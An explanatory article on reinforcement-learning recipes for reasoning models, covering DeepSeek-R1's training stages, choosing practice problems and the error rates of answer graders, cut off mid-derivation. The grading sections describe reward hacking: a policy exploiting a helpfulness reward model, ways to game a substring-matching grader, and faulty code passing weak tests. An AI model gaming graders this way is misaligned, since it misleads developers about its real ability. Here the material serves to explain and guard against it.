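# Reinforcement learning for longer chain-of-thought reasoning: the training recipe and what it changes

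## The recipe in outline

Reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning trains a language model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The model attempts each practice problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Over thousands of updates, the written reasoning usually grows much longer, and scores in mathematics, programming and science rise. Developers call the resulting systems "reasoning models". OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and a detailed account of its training.

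### What the model starts with

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. In a process called sampling, software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Because each draw is random, one question can yield many different answers. The training depends on this variety because identical attempts at a problem would leave nothing to choose between.

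The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets them by making the network predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. DeepSeek pretrained the model it later turned into R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A model at this stage, called a base model, continues text plausibly but isn't necessarily useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. Their remedy at OpenAI was instruction tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to sample requests and the team trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers.

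A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work on "scratchpads" and on arithmetic in natural-language steps. It became standard practice after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a large model could write such steps without extra training. They put eight worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitated the format. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples contained only answers, but when they included steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, adding steps to the examples raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models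 did not benefit; the 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models generally wrote fluent but illogical chains.

Wei and colleagues tested why writing steps helps by running two controls on another Google model, LaMDA, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without a chain of thought and 14.3% with one. When it printed a row of dots in place of the steps, it scored 6.4%, so extra tokens alone did not help. When it gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, it scored 6.1%. The steps need content and must come before the answer, so the model can use them when predicting it. A model that writes better steps should therefore reach the right answer more often, which makes the chain of thought worth training.

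### The loop on one problem

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the next token. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, including the reasoning and the answer, sampled from the policy. The reward is the number that a grader assigns to the rollout.

DeepSeek's report prints a competition problem that serves well as an example. Let $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ be positive real numbers that add up to 17, and let $S_n$ be the smallest value that the following sum can take:

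$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$$

The task is to find the only $n$ for which $S_n$ is a whole number. The minimum, $S_n$, is $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. If this equals a whole number $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. The only factorization that works is 1 × 289, which gives $m = 145$, $n^2 = 144$ and $n = 12$.

The loop starts by sampling responses to a prompt that contains the problem and an instruction to reason first and then state the answer in a fixed format. The model might produce four rollouts. The first contains the full derivation and ends in 12. The second assumes without proof that each $a_k$ is proportional to $2k - 1$, which is true, and also ends in 12. The third is correct down to $n^2 = 144$ but reports 144 as the answer. The fourth solves for $m$ by mistake and reports 145.

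A short program then grades each rollout by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the stored answer, 12. The two rollouts that ended in 12 receive a reward of 1, and the other two receive 0. The group's average reward is 0.5, so two rollouts are above average and two are below.

The update then changes the weights slightly, making the tokens of above-average rollouts a little more probable in their contexts and the tokens of below-average ones a little less probable. An algorithm, GRPO in DeepSeek's case, determines the size of each change. The cycle repeats with other problems and with rollouts from the updated model.

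A real run follows the same steps at a much larger scale. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, for 10,400 updates. Each update used 512 rollouts, 16 for each of 32 problems. To save time, the engineers generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them across 16 updates, so some rollouts came from a slightly outdated copy of the policy.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the cycle as sampling many answers, updating the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this on the same data. The number of passes over the data varies widely. Lambert describes hundreds or thousands of passes over a few problems, while DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made only 1.6 passes over its collection. The basic loop has stayed the same, though. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks automatically, still describes a checker that returns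 1 or 0 and an update that favors the answers that scored 1.

### No grade for the reasoning

In the example, the grader checked only the final number, so the rollout with the unproved assumption received full reward. The rollout that reported 144 received none, although nearly all of its mathematics was sound, and the update made its good steps slightly less probable along with the bad one. Training still works because it averages over a very large number of rollouts, and sound steps lead to right answers more often than unsound ones do.

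Grading only the final answer can misjudge the reasoning behind it. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains of thought that ended in a correct answer and found two that had reached it by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a calculation error or a single missing step. These figures suggest that the grade is a decent guide to the reasoning when the answer is right, but only a rough one when it is wrong. However, the problems were at grade-school level, and nobody had trained the model against a grader. Training could change the proportions, since it rewards a correct answer reached by luck as much as one reached by valid reasoning.

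DeepSeek deliberately did not grade the content of R1-Zero's reasoning, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find by itself. They rewarded the correct answer and, with equal weight, the use of tags that separate the reasoning from the answer. The content of R1's reasoning also went largely ungraded, with two exceptions. Because R1-Zero had tended to mix English and Chinese, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. A model also scored each response for safety, including its reasoning.

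### How this differs from training on preferences

Reinforcement learning had been part of chatbot training for years before reasoning models, but the reward came from a different source. After instruction tuning, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several outputs for the same prompt. They used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the policy's score from the reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred the outputs of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

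Some requests have no answer key, which leaves little alternative to a reward model. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good answer is clear and helpful. By contrast, the sum of all primes below 20 is 77, and a line of code can check that answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented model, kept the RLHF objective, replaced the reward model with this kind of checking function, and called the result reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to use "ground truth" instead of "verifiable" in the name. "Verifiable" is broader because it also covers tasks such as programming, where many solutions can be correct and a set of tests can verify any one of them.

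Replacing the reward model with an answer check matters most when training runs for a long time. A reward model estimates human judgment imperfectly, and the longer the policy trains against it, the more the policy drifts towards text that the model overrates. DeepSeek saw this with its own helpfulness reward model, when the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. For that reason, the company used no neural reward models on R1-Zero's reasoning tasks and limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training. Comparing a number with a stored answer leaves much less room for such drift.

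### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

Researchers were training models on their own solutions before the term RLVR existed. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to write reasoning and an answer for every question in a dataset. They threw away the solutions with wrong answers, fine-tuned the model on the rest, and had the improved model write the next batch. GPT-J then scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

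Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their filter approximates a policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, in which each attempt changes the weights in proportion to its reward. An attempt with reward 0 changes nothing, so STaR learned only from successes and stalled once the remaining problems were all too hard. To get around this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and then trained it on the reasoning as though there had been no hint. The loop in the example above also learns from wrong attempts, by making them less likely. But when every rollout fails, all the rewards equal the average, so the model still learns nothing from that problem.

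The results that drew wide attention came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour competition for strong high-school students run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Its 15 questions all have integer answers from 0 to 999, so a program can grade each answer by comparing two integers, with no ambiguity about notation. Guessing is "almost futile", according to Art of Problem Solving's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*.

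The usual measure is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. Since one attempt per question would give a noisy figure, DeepSeek estimates it by sampling $k$ responses to each question and averaging:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and for AIME $k$ is 64. A question that the model gets right 16 times out of 64 contributes 0.25, so a score of 50% need not mean that the model reliably solves half the paper. (A related measure, pass@k, asks whether at least one of several attempts succeeds.)

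OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME with one attempt per question. GPT-4o, the company's earlier model, solved 12% according to the main text and 9.3% according to the appendix. The accuracy of o1 rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent reasoning when answering.

DeepSeek's report followed in January 2025 and appeared in *Nature* that September. R1-Zero began as a base model with no instruction tuning and no examples of long reasoning. Its pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. R1, which went through several more training stages, reached 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. R1-Zero's gain is better evidence of what reinforcement learning does, because the model had no other training between its two scores.

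The leading laboratories publish little about their recipes. In announcing o1, OpenAI credited a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but did not name the algorithm, the training problems or the grader. It also hides o1's raw chain of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Detailed evidence comes mostly from open models, whose developers release the weights and sometimes the data. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Of these, 24 came with open weights, but only 10 with all or most of the training data, and none is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Lambert also warns that a report may leave out techniques the model's developers used. Findings from open models are solid evidence about those models, but outsiders can only guess how closely the leading laboratories' recipes resemble the open ones.

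## Choosing the starting model and the practice problems

Developers have to choose the starting model and the practice problems together, because the model learns only from problems that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

### Three places to start

The simplest option is zero RL, which applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that solutions written by people often leave out where the writer reconsiders or checks a step, so a model trained to copy them may not learn to do either. But R1-Zero mixed languages, wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which its training problems didn't cover.

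An ordinary instruction-tuned model already answers in the requested format and has usually had some safety training. Microsoft started from one, Phi-4, to build its 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, compared Phi-4 with an earlier checkpoint that had not yet had the usual instruction and safety training, fine-tuning both on long reasoning examples. The two did about equally well on reasoning tests, and Phi-4 did slightly better on safety, so the team kept Phi-4. This is some evidence that instruction tuning doesn't spoil a model for reasoning, but the comparison covered only supervised training. DeepSeek reports no reinforcement learning run that started from its instruction-tuned model, V3, so its results don't settle the matter either.

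The third option is a cold start, a short round of supervised training on long reasoning examples before reinforcement learning begins. The rollouts are then readable from the first update and already contain some checking and backtracking. But this requires good examples, and the model may copy their style without learning the reasoning skill.

### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

R1 went through two rounds of supervised training and two of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tested a checkpoint after each round and named the first three Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. The table also includes R1-Zero and V3, which share R1's base model, V3-Base. All figures are percentages.

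| Checkpoint | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base + reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base + cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 + reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| Dev3 | V3-Base + about 800,000 supervised examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
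| R1 | Dev3 + reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |
| V3 | V3-Base + ordinary instruction tuning and reinforcement learning | 39.2 | 59.1 | 36.2 | 86.1 |

GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems. IF-Eval measures whether a response obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences.

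To make the cold-start examples, DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning prompts, sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each, and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. V3 then tidied the reasoning and translated it into the language of the question. Human annotators also rewrote some solutions in a conversational style, a language model produced more in the same style, and people checked the results. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek chose this style mainly for the product, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but it may also lead them to trust the model more than they should.

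Fine-tuning V3-Base on these examples produced Dev1, which followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Dev1 was a fresh copy of the base model that had only imitated a few thousand solutions, whereas R1-Zero had been through 10,400 updates of reinforcement learning. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME when R1-Zero's training began, so on that measure the cold start raised the score by more than 40 points rather than lowering it. It didn't pass on everything R1-Zero had learned, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Rewriting the solutions for readability may also have lowered the AIME score, though DeepSeek did not test this separately. On LiveCodeBench, Dev1 beat R1-Zero.

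The effect of reinforcement learning in this pipeline is clearest between Dev1 and Dev2, because training continued from the same weights. The AIME score rose by 15 points, while the IF-Eval score barely changed.

DeepSeek then used Dev2 to generate training data. Dev2 attempted a large set of problems several times each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct solutions, a procedure known as rejection sampling. The engineers also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, to which they added about 200,000 on subjects such as writing, translation and factual questions. They then fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection to produce Dev3. Although Dev3 used none of Dev2's weights, it scored 4 points higher than Dev2 on AIME.

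The final round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning problems with general requests. The AIME score rose by less than 2 points, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses to everyday requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%.

R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but lower on GPQA Diamond and much lower on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). The extra stages made its reasoning readable, improved its coding and greatly improved its instruction following, with some loss of performance in mathematics and science.

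### What earlier training makes possible

DeepSeek's first attempts at zero RL, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, failed. The responses grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve, so DeepSeek recommends starting with a large model. But size can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment in *DeepSeek-R1*, Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

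DeepSeek chose that model partly because it was released before o1, so its pretraining text could not have included reasoning written by o1-style models. V3-Base's pretraining text could have. DeepSeek collected that text from the web and found that some pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A base model can therefore have been trained on a lot of worked reasoning, even if nobody intended this.

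Outsiders rarely know what data a base model was trained on, so one way to study the effect of pretraining is to train a small model from scratch. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems. They controlled the number of arithmetic operations in each problem separately from its story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

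Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations set in one story and problems of only two operations set in another. They varied how common the second story was, then gave every model the same reinforcement learning, with half the problems in each story. Models that had seen the second story in none or 0.1% of their pretraining data failed to transfer their skills to it, while those that had seen it in 1% learned to solve even its 20-operation problems. Reinforcement learning could combine simple steps into long solutions, but only if the model already knew those steps in the new setting. The 1% threshold may not hold for large models, since it comes from tiny models on one kind of problem, but the dependence on earlier exposure probably does.

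Developers can fill such gaps with mid-training, a further round of next-token prediction on a narrower selection of text, between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning. They had pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 operations. For problems with 11 to 14, using 80% of the computation for mid-training and 20% for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. For problems with 15 to 20, a larger share of reinforcement learning worked better, but mid-training followed by reinforcement learning still beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Mid-training may also explain why Alibaba's Qwen models respond better to reinforcement learning than Meta's Llama models. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which Llama models caught up after mid-training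 on structured reasoning data.

Phi-4-reasoning shows what reinforcement learning can add when supervised training has already produced most of the improvement. Abdin and colleagues first fine-tuned Phi-4 on more than 1.4 million examples, with reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. They then ran GRPO for 90 updates, using 64 mathematics problems in each, or about 6,000 in total. The AIME score rose by more than 10%, and further updates brought no more gains. They suggest that the model was close to its ceiling, but they also cut off rollouts at about 31,000 tokens, which may have limited it. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because they picked the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score and report that a model's average over five runs of AIME can shift by 5 to 10 points when the test is repeated.

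Small models need particular care with a cold start. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 220,000 solutions written by R1, and measured their average accuracy on three mathematics tests. With 8,000 examples, accuracy fell across the model families. Google's Gemma 3 1B dropped to about a quarter of its original score, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 50% to 45%. With 32,000 examples, the Qwen model reached 66%. The two weakest models remained below their original scores even with all 220,000.

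Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to models learning to imitate the look of long reasoning before they could do it well. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection rose from under 5% to about 75%. To see whether the extra length hurt accuracy, they tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, which needs no choice of strategy. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen's responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30% because it had more chances to make mistakes and was not yet good at catching them.

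Reinforcement learning did not repair this damage. Luo and colleagues trained three Qwen models of up to 3 billion parameters from different starting points. The instruction-tuned models with no long examples gained little, and those that began with 8,000 stayed below them throughout training. Those that began with 128,000 improved faster and finished much higher, including the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which had scored below the original model when reinforcement learning began. A cold start of a few thousand examples was enough for R1, which has 671 billion parameters, but the same number can leave a small model worse off than no cold start.

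### Finding problems that a program can check

R1's reasoning problems came in four types. The counts below are from the summary table in *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Type | Number | Contents | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Exam and competition questions, up to international olympiad level | A number, expression or equation |
| Programming | 17,000 | Contest problems and software bugs | Code that passes a set of tests |
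| Science | 22,000 | Multiple-choice questions, nearly half of them on chemistry | One of four to eight options |
| Logic | 15,000 | Brain-teasers, ciphers, deduction and number puzzles | An option or a number |

(For programming, the text of the report gives a higher total: 17,000 contest problems plus 8,000 bugs from real GitHub projects.)

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to check automatically whether a proof is correct. That excludes much of what mathematicians do, and many of the best olympiad problems. One workaround is to turn a proof problem into a question with a short answer. Abdin and colleagues give an example in which the original task was to prove that a triangle $ABC$ is isosceles, given $M$ on side $AB$ and $N$ on side $BC$. Triangles $AMC$ and $CNA$ have equal perimeters, and so do triangles $ANB$ and $CMB$. In the rewritten version, $AB = 13$ and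 $BC = 10$, and the task is to find the length of $AC$.

The new question is easy to grade, but it is flawed. The first pair of perimeters gives $AM + MC = CN + NA$, and the second gives $MC - AM = NA - CN$. Adding and subtracting these equations gives $MC = NA$ and $AM = CN$. Triangles $AMC$ and $CNA$ then have three equal sides, so the angles of $ABC$ at $A$ and $C$ are equal, and $AB$ must equal $BC$. No triangle with sides of 13 and 10 can satisfy the conditions unless $M$ and $N$ sit on the corners $A$ and $C$, in which case $AC$ could have many lengths. Rewritten problems therefore need checking before their stored answers are used for grading, though we can't tell from one example how common such errors are.

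The subjects of the practice problems affect where the model improves. Abdin and colleagues used only mathematics for reinforcement learning and suggest this may explain their model's LiveCodeBench results. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests take a long time to run, and it reports no huge improvement from V3 to R1 in that area.

### Matching difficulty to the model

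Once they have a pool of checkable problems, developers can estimate how hard each one is for their model by sampling several attempts and recording the share that succeed, known as the pass rate. If the pass rate is $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

At a pass rate of 50%, almost every group is mixed. At 5%, just over half are, and at 1%, only about 15%. The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 99% of the time is as unproductive as one it solves 1% of the time.

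Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly. They took the model pretrained on problems with 2 to 10 operations and used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on easier or harder problems. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, worked best. It raised pass@128 (at least one success in 128 attempts) by up to 42% on problems harder than those in pretraining. The benefit disappeared when the practice problems were familiar or far too hard.

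They advise keeping problems that the model usually fails on a single attempt but can solve if given many. The pool needs updating during training, because some problems that were too hard become solvable and others become too easy. Repeatedly measuring how often the model solves each problem produces an easy-to-hard order without anyone ranking the problems in advance.

A cruder approach is to use difficulty labels that people have assigned. MATH, a collection of competition problems, sorts its problems into five levels. Luo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their smallest model on levels 1 to 4 and their two larger models on levels 3 to 5, following earlier work on which levels suit each size.

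Some problems have no reliable stored answer for computing a pass rate, so Abdin and colleagues used a strong model's most common answer as a stand-in and measured how often a weaker model, such as Phi-4, agreed with it. They kept problems where the gap between the two models left room for improvement, and had other models estimate how many reasoning steps each problem required. The method is practical, but a problem can be wrongly classified as difficult when the strong model's answer is wrong.

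### Keeping test questions out

A high test score means little if the model has already seen the questions. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or its reference solution. For mathematics alone, this removed about six million pretraining texts. The mathematics problems for R1's supervised and reinforcement training came only from competitions held before 2023.

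This kind of filter misses paraphrases, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges. Paraphrased AIME 2024 questions could have passed through it, since V3-Base's pretraining text runs to July 2024, several months after the exam. AIME 2025, which is newer than that text, is a better check. R1 solved 75% of its questions and o1 solved 80%. R1's score was only about 5 points lower than on the 2024 exam, so memorized questions are unlikely to explain most of its result.

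Test questions can also influence a model without appearing in its training data. DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set, the test that developers use to decide what to try next. Abdin and colleagues filtered their data against more than 20 tests, including AIME 2024, but also used AIME 2024 to compare training recipes and pick the final checkpoint. Such choices favor whatever suits those 30 questions. Abdin and colleagues' AIME 2025 results are more trustworthy because that exam came out after they had finalized the data.

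### A trillion-parameter pipeline from 2026

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, describe a more recent pipeline that puts many of the same pieces in a different order. The team, mainly from Ant Group and Renmin University of China, started with a base model of one trillion parameters and used no reasoning examples written by people. The result, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, went through four stages:

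1. Reinforcement learning on the base model began with easier problems and moved to harder ones after 2,800 updates. The response window, which is the maximum length of a rollout during training, grew from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens along the way.
2. The trained model solved each problem several times. The team kept the shortest correct solution, had the model cut anything redundant, and fine-tuned the original base model on the results.
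3. A second round of reinforcement learning used a loss that doesn't favor long responses.
4. A third round sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, each with its own instruction and length limit, so that users could choose how long the model should reason.

On AIME 2026, the score rose from 84.2% after the first stage to 88.1% after the second and 92.5% after the third. The fourth stage made the model more flexible but slightly less accurate. With an extended context window at test time, the score fell from 93.2% to 91.4% at the longest setting. The medium setting scored 90.8% with well under half the tokens. Tang and colleagues attribute the loss to a lack of very long training examples and to interference between the three levels.

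The second stage resembles R1's cold start. In both pipelines, reinforcement learning produced a capable model with untidy reasoning, and the developers then trained the base model on that model's best solutions, cleaned up. DeepSeek relied on people to make the reasoning readable, whereas Tang and colleagues used automatic checks and the model itself to select and trim the solutions.

Their results also support DeepSeek's advice to start with a large model. A 104-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after the first stage, 19 points below the larger model. Ring-2.5-1T-Zero trails most of the leading models in the team's comparison, which lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 94.6%, Kimi K2.6 at 96.4% and GPT-5.5 at 98.3%. Those models differ from it in both pretraining and later stages, so the gap doesn't show how much, if anything, the team lost by not using human-written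 reasoning.

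## Grading the answers: matching rules, unit tests and judge models

R1-Zero's training used more than five million rollouts, and a program had to decide whether to reward each one. A grader with a 1% error rate would misgrade more than 50,000 of them. Each error is either a false positive, which rewards a wrong answer, or a false negative, which rejects a correct one.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on these errors, sorts graders into three groups. Answer checkers use rules to compare the final answer with a stored one. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by running a program on unit tests, which give it an input and compare its output with the expected one. Model-based graders use a language model to judge the response against a reference. All three need a correct answer key or test, so none can make up for a flawed problem like Abdin and colleagues'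 impossible triangle.

### Matching rules

A matching rule first extracts the answer from a fixed place in the response, such as a box. It then normalizes the answer by removing differences that don't affect its value, such as extra spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer. It can compare the two character by character, as numbers within a small tolerance, or as algebraic expressions.

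Comparing characters is enough for AIME's integer answers, but it fails on many other problems. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give an example in which the model's answer is on the left and the reference is on the right:

$$\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6} = \frac{6 - e^2}{6e^2}$$

The two sides are equal but written differently, so a rule that compares characters rejects the answer. A numerical comparison would evaluate both to about −0.0313. A symbolic comparison would subtract one from the other and simplify the result to zero. DeepSeek used SymPy, a Python library for algebra, to compare expressions when it filtered R1's cold-start examples.

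Looser rules accept more right answers but can also accept wrong ones. A numerical rule with a tolerance of 0.1%, for example, would accept 22/7 for π. In practice, rules tend to be too strict. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of graders for mathematics, found that rules often reject right answers, especially when the policy is strong.

Answers in words are harder still to grade. In *LoongRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answer questions about document collections of about 16,000 tokens. They repeated the training with four different graders and measured the average score on five question-answering tests. The model scored 48.9 before this training.

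| Grader | What earns a reward | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | Overlap with the reference | 65.1 |
| Judge model (DeepSeek-V3) | A verdict that the answer agrees with the reference | 66.9 |
| Exact match | The same text as the reference | 69.2 |
| Two-way substring match | An answer that contains the reference, or the reverse | 72.4 |

(The paper prints 65.2 for the judge model, but its five scores average 66.9.)

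Substring matching beat exact matching almost entirely because of two tests, NarrativeQA and QASPER, where scores were 7 to 9 points higher. On the other three, the difference was less than a point. But a model could exploit the substring rule by answering with a single letter that occurs in the reference, or by listing every name in the documents. The scores don't suggest that the model learned to do either, but a longer run would give it more chances to.

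### Unit tests

For programming problems, the main difficulty is getting good tests. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from the contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder, which don't publish their original tests, so it had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write short Python programs that generate test inputs for each problem.

The engineers filtered these tests in two steps. They first ran the tests on submissions known to be correct and discarded any test that a correct submission failed, since the test itself was at fault. They then selected tests that exposed errors in submissions known to be incorrect, because a valid test may not catch any errors.

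A coding problem in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how an incorrect program can receive full reward. Given a string of letters and a number $k$, the program must count the substrings that meet two conditions: every letter in the substring occurs exactly $k$ times, and neighboring letters are at most two places apart in the alphabet. The sample inputs are "igigee" with $k = 2$, where the answer is 3, and "aaabbbccc" with $k = 3$, where the answer is 6. Neighboring letters in these strings are never more than two places apart, so a program that ignores the second condition gets both answers right. If these were the only tests, it would receive full reward.

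Adding large random tests doesn't necessarily help. One of DeepSeek's example generators draws 10,000 random letters and a random $k$ between 1 and 10,000. For almost any such $k$, no substring meets even the first condition, so the faulty program also prints the correct answer, 0. Such a test can catch a program that is too slow, but rarely this mistake. Another generator works much better because it alternates two random letters. In "adadad…" with $k = 2$, the faulty program counts every "adad", while a correct program counts none because "a" and "d" are three places apart in the alphabet.

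The filter would keep the useful test if at least one of the incorrect submissions had ignored the second condition. It therefore selects tests that catch mistakes people have already made. A model may make different ones, and no finite set of tests can prove that a program is correct on every input.

### Judge models

When no rule can compare the answers reliably, developers can use a judge model. DeepSeek used V3 as the judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the answer to evaluate. The prompt asked for an analysis, then a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", in a machine-readable format. It defined a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion", and an incorrect one as containing major errors or missing the point of the question. Neither definition clearly covers a right answer reached by a different method, or one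 with a minor slip.

DeepSeek used this judge to select some of the 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised training, but not to reward R1's reasoning during reinforcement learning. It wanted to avoid the risk of exploitation, which it had seen with its helpfulness reward model, and the extra resources and complexity of retraining a learned grader. A judge's mistakes do less damage in data selection. They let in some bad examples, but the model that wrote the solutions gets no feedback on which mistakes the judge accepts, so it can't learn to make more of them.

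Tang and colleagues took that risk with Ring-2.5-1T-Zero. They began with a matching rule, but it became unreliable as the problems got harder, because more answers had several valid forms or required some understanding to grade. They replaced it with a judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. The judge received the response and the reference answer, and its yes-or-no verdict was the accuracy reward.

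Whether a judge is worth the extra compute depends on the answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with a matching rule to training with judge models, and found that a strong judge is highly important when answers are hard to verify. It matters less for competition problems, where many answers are plain numbers. But a judge isn't automatically better than a strict rule, even for answers in words. In *LoongRL*, training with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge gave worse results than exact matching, although exact matching rejected some essentially correct answers.

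### How much harm a given error rate does

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves 20% of its problems, 200 of every 1,000 answers are right, and the grader rewards 180 of them. It also rewards 40 of the 800 wrong answers, so 18% of the 220 rewarded answers are wrong. If the model solves only 2%, the grader rewards 18 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so 73% of the rewarded answers are wrong.

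| Problems the model solves | Rewarded answers that are wrong | Rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 49% |

False positives are therefore the bigger concern when problems are hard for the model, and false negatives when it solves most of them. With a strong model, about half of the grader's rejections in this example are mistakes, even though it is no stricter than before.

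A model can still learn when most of the rewarded answers are wrong, because the update depends on how each rollout compares with the average for its problem. Let $p$ be the chance that a rollout is right, TPR the share of right answers that the grader accepts (the true-positive rate), and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false-positive rate). The average reward is then $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. Subtracting this from the expected reward of a right answer and of a wrong answer gives:

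$$\text{right: } (1-p)\,J \qquad \text{wrong: } -p\,J \qquad \text{where } J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

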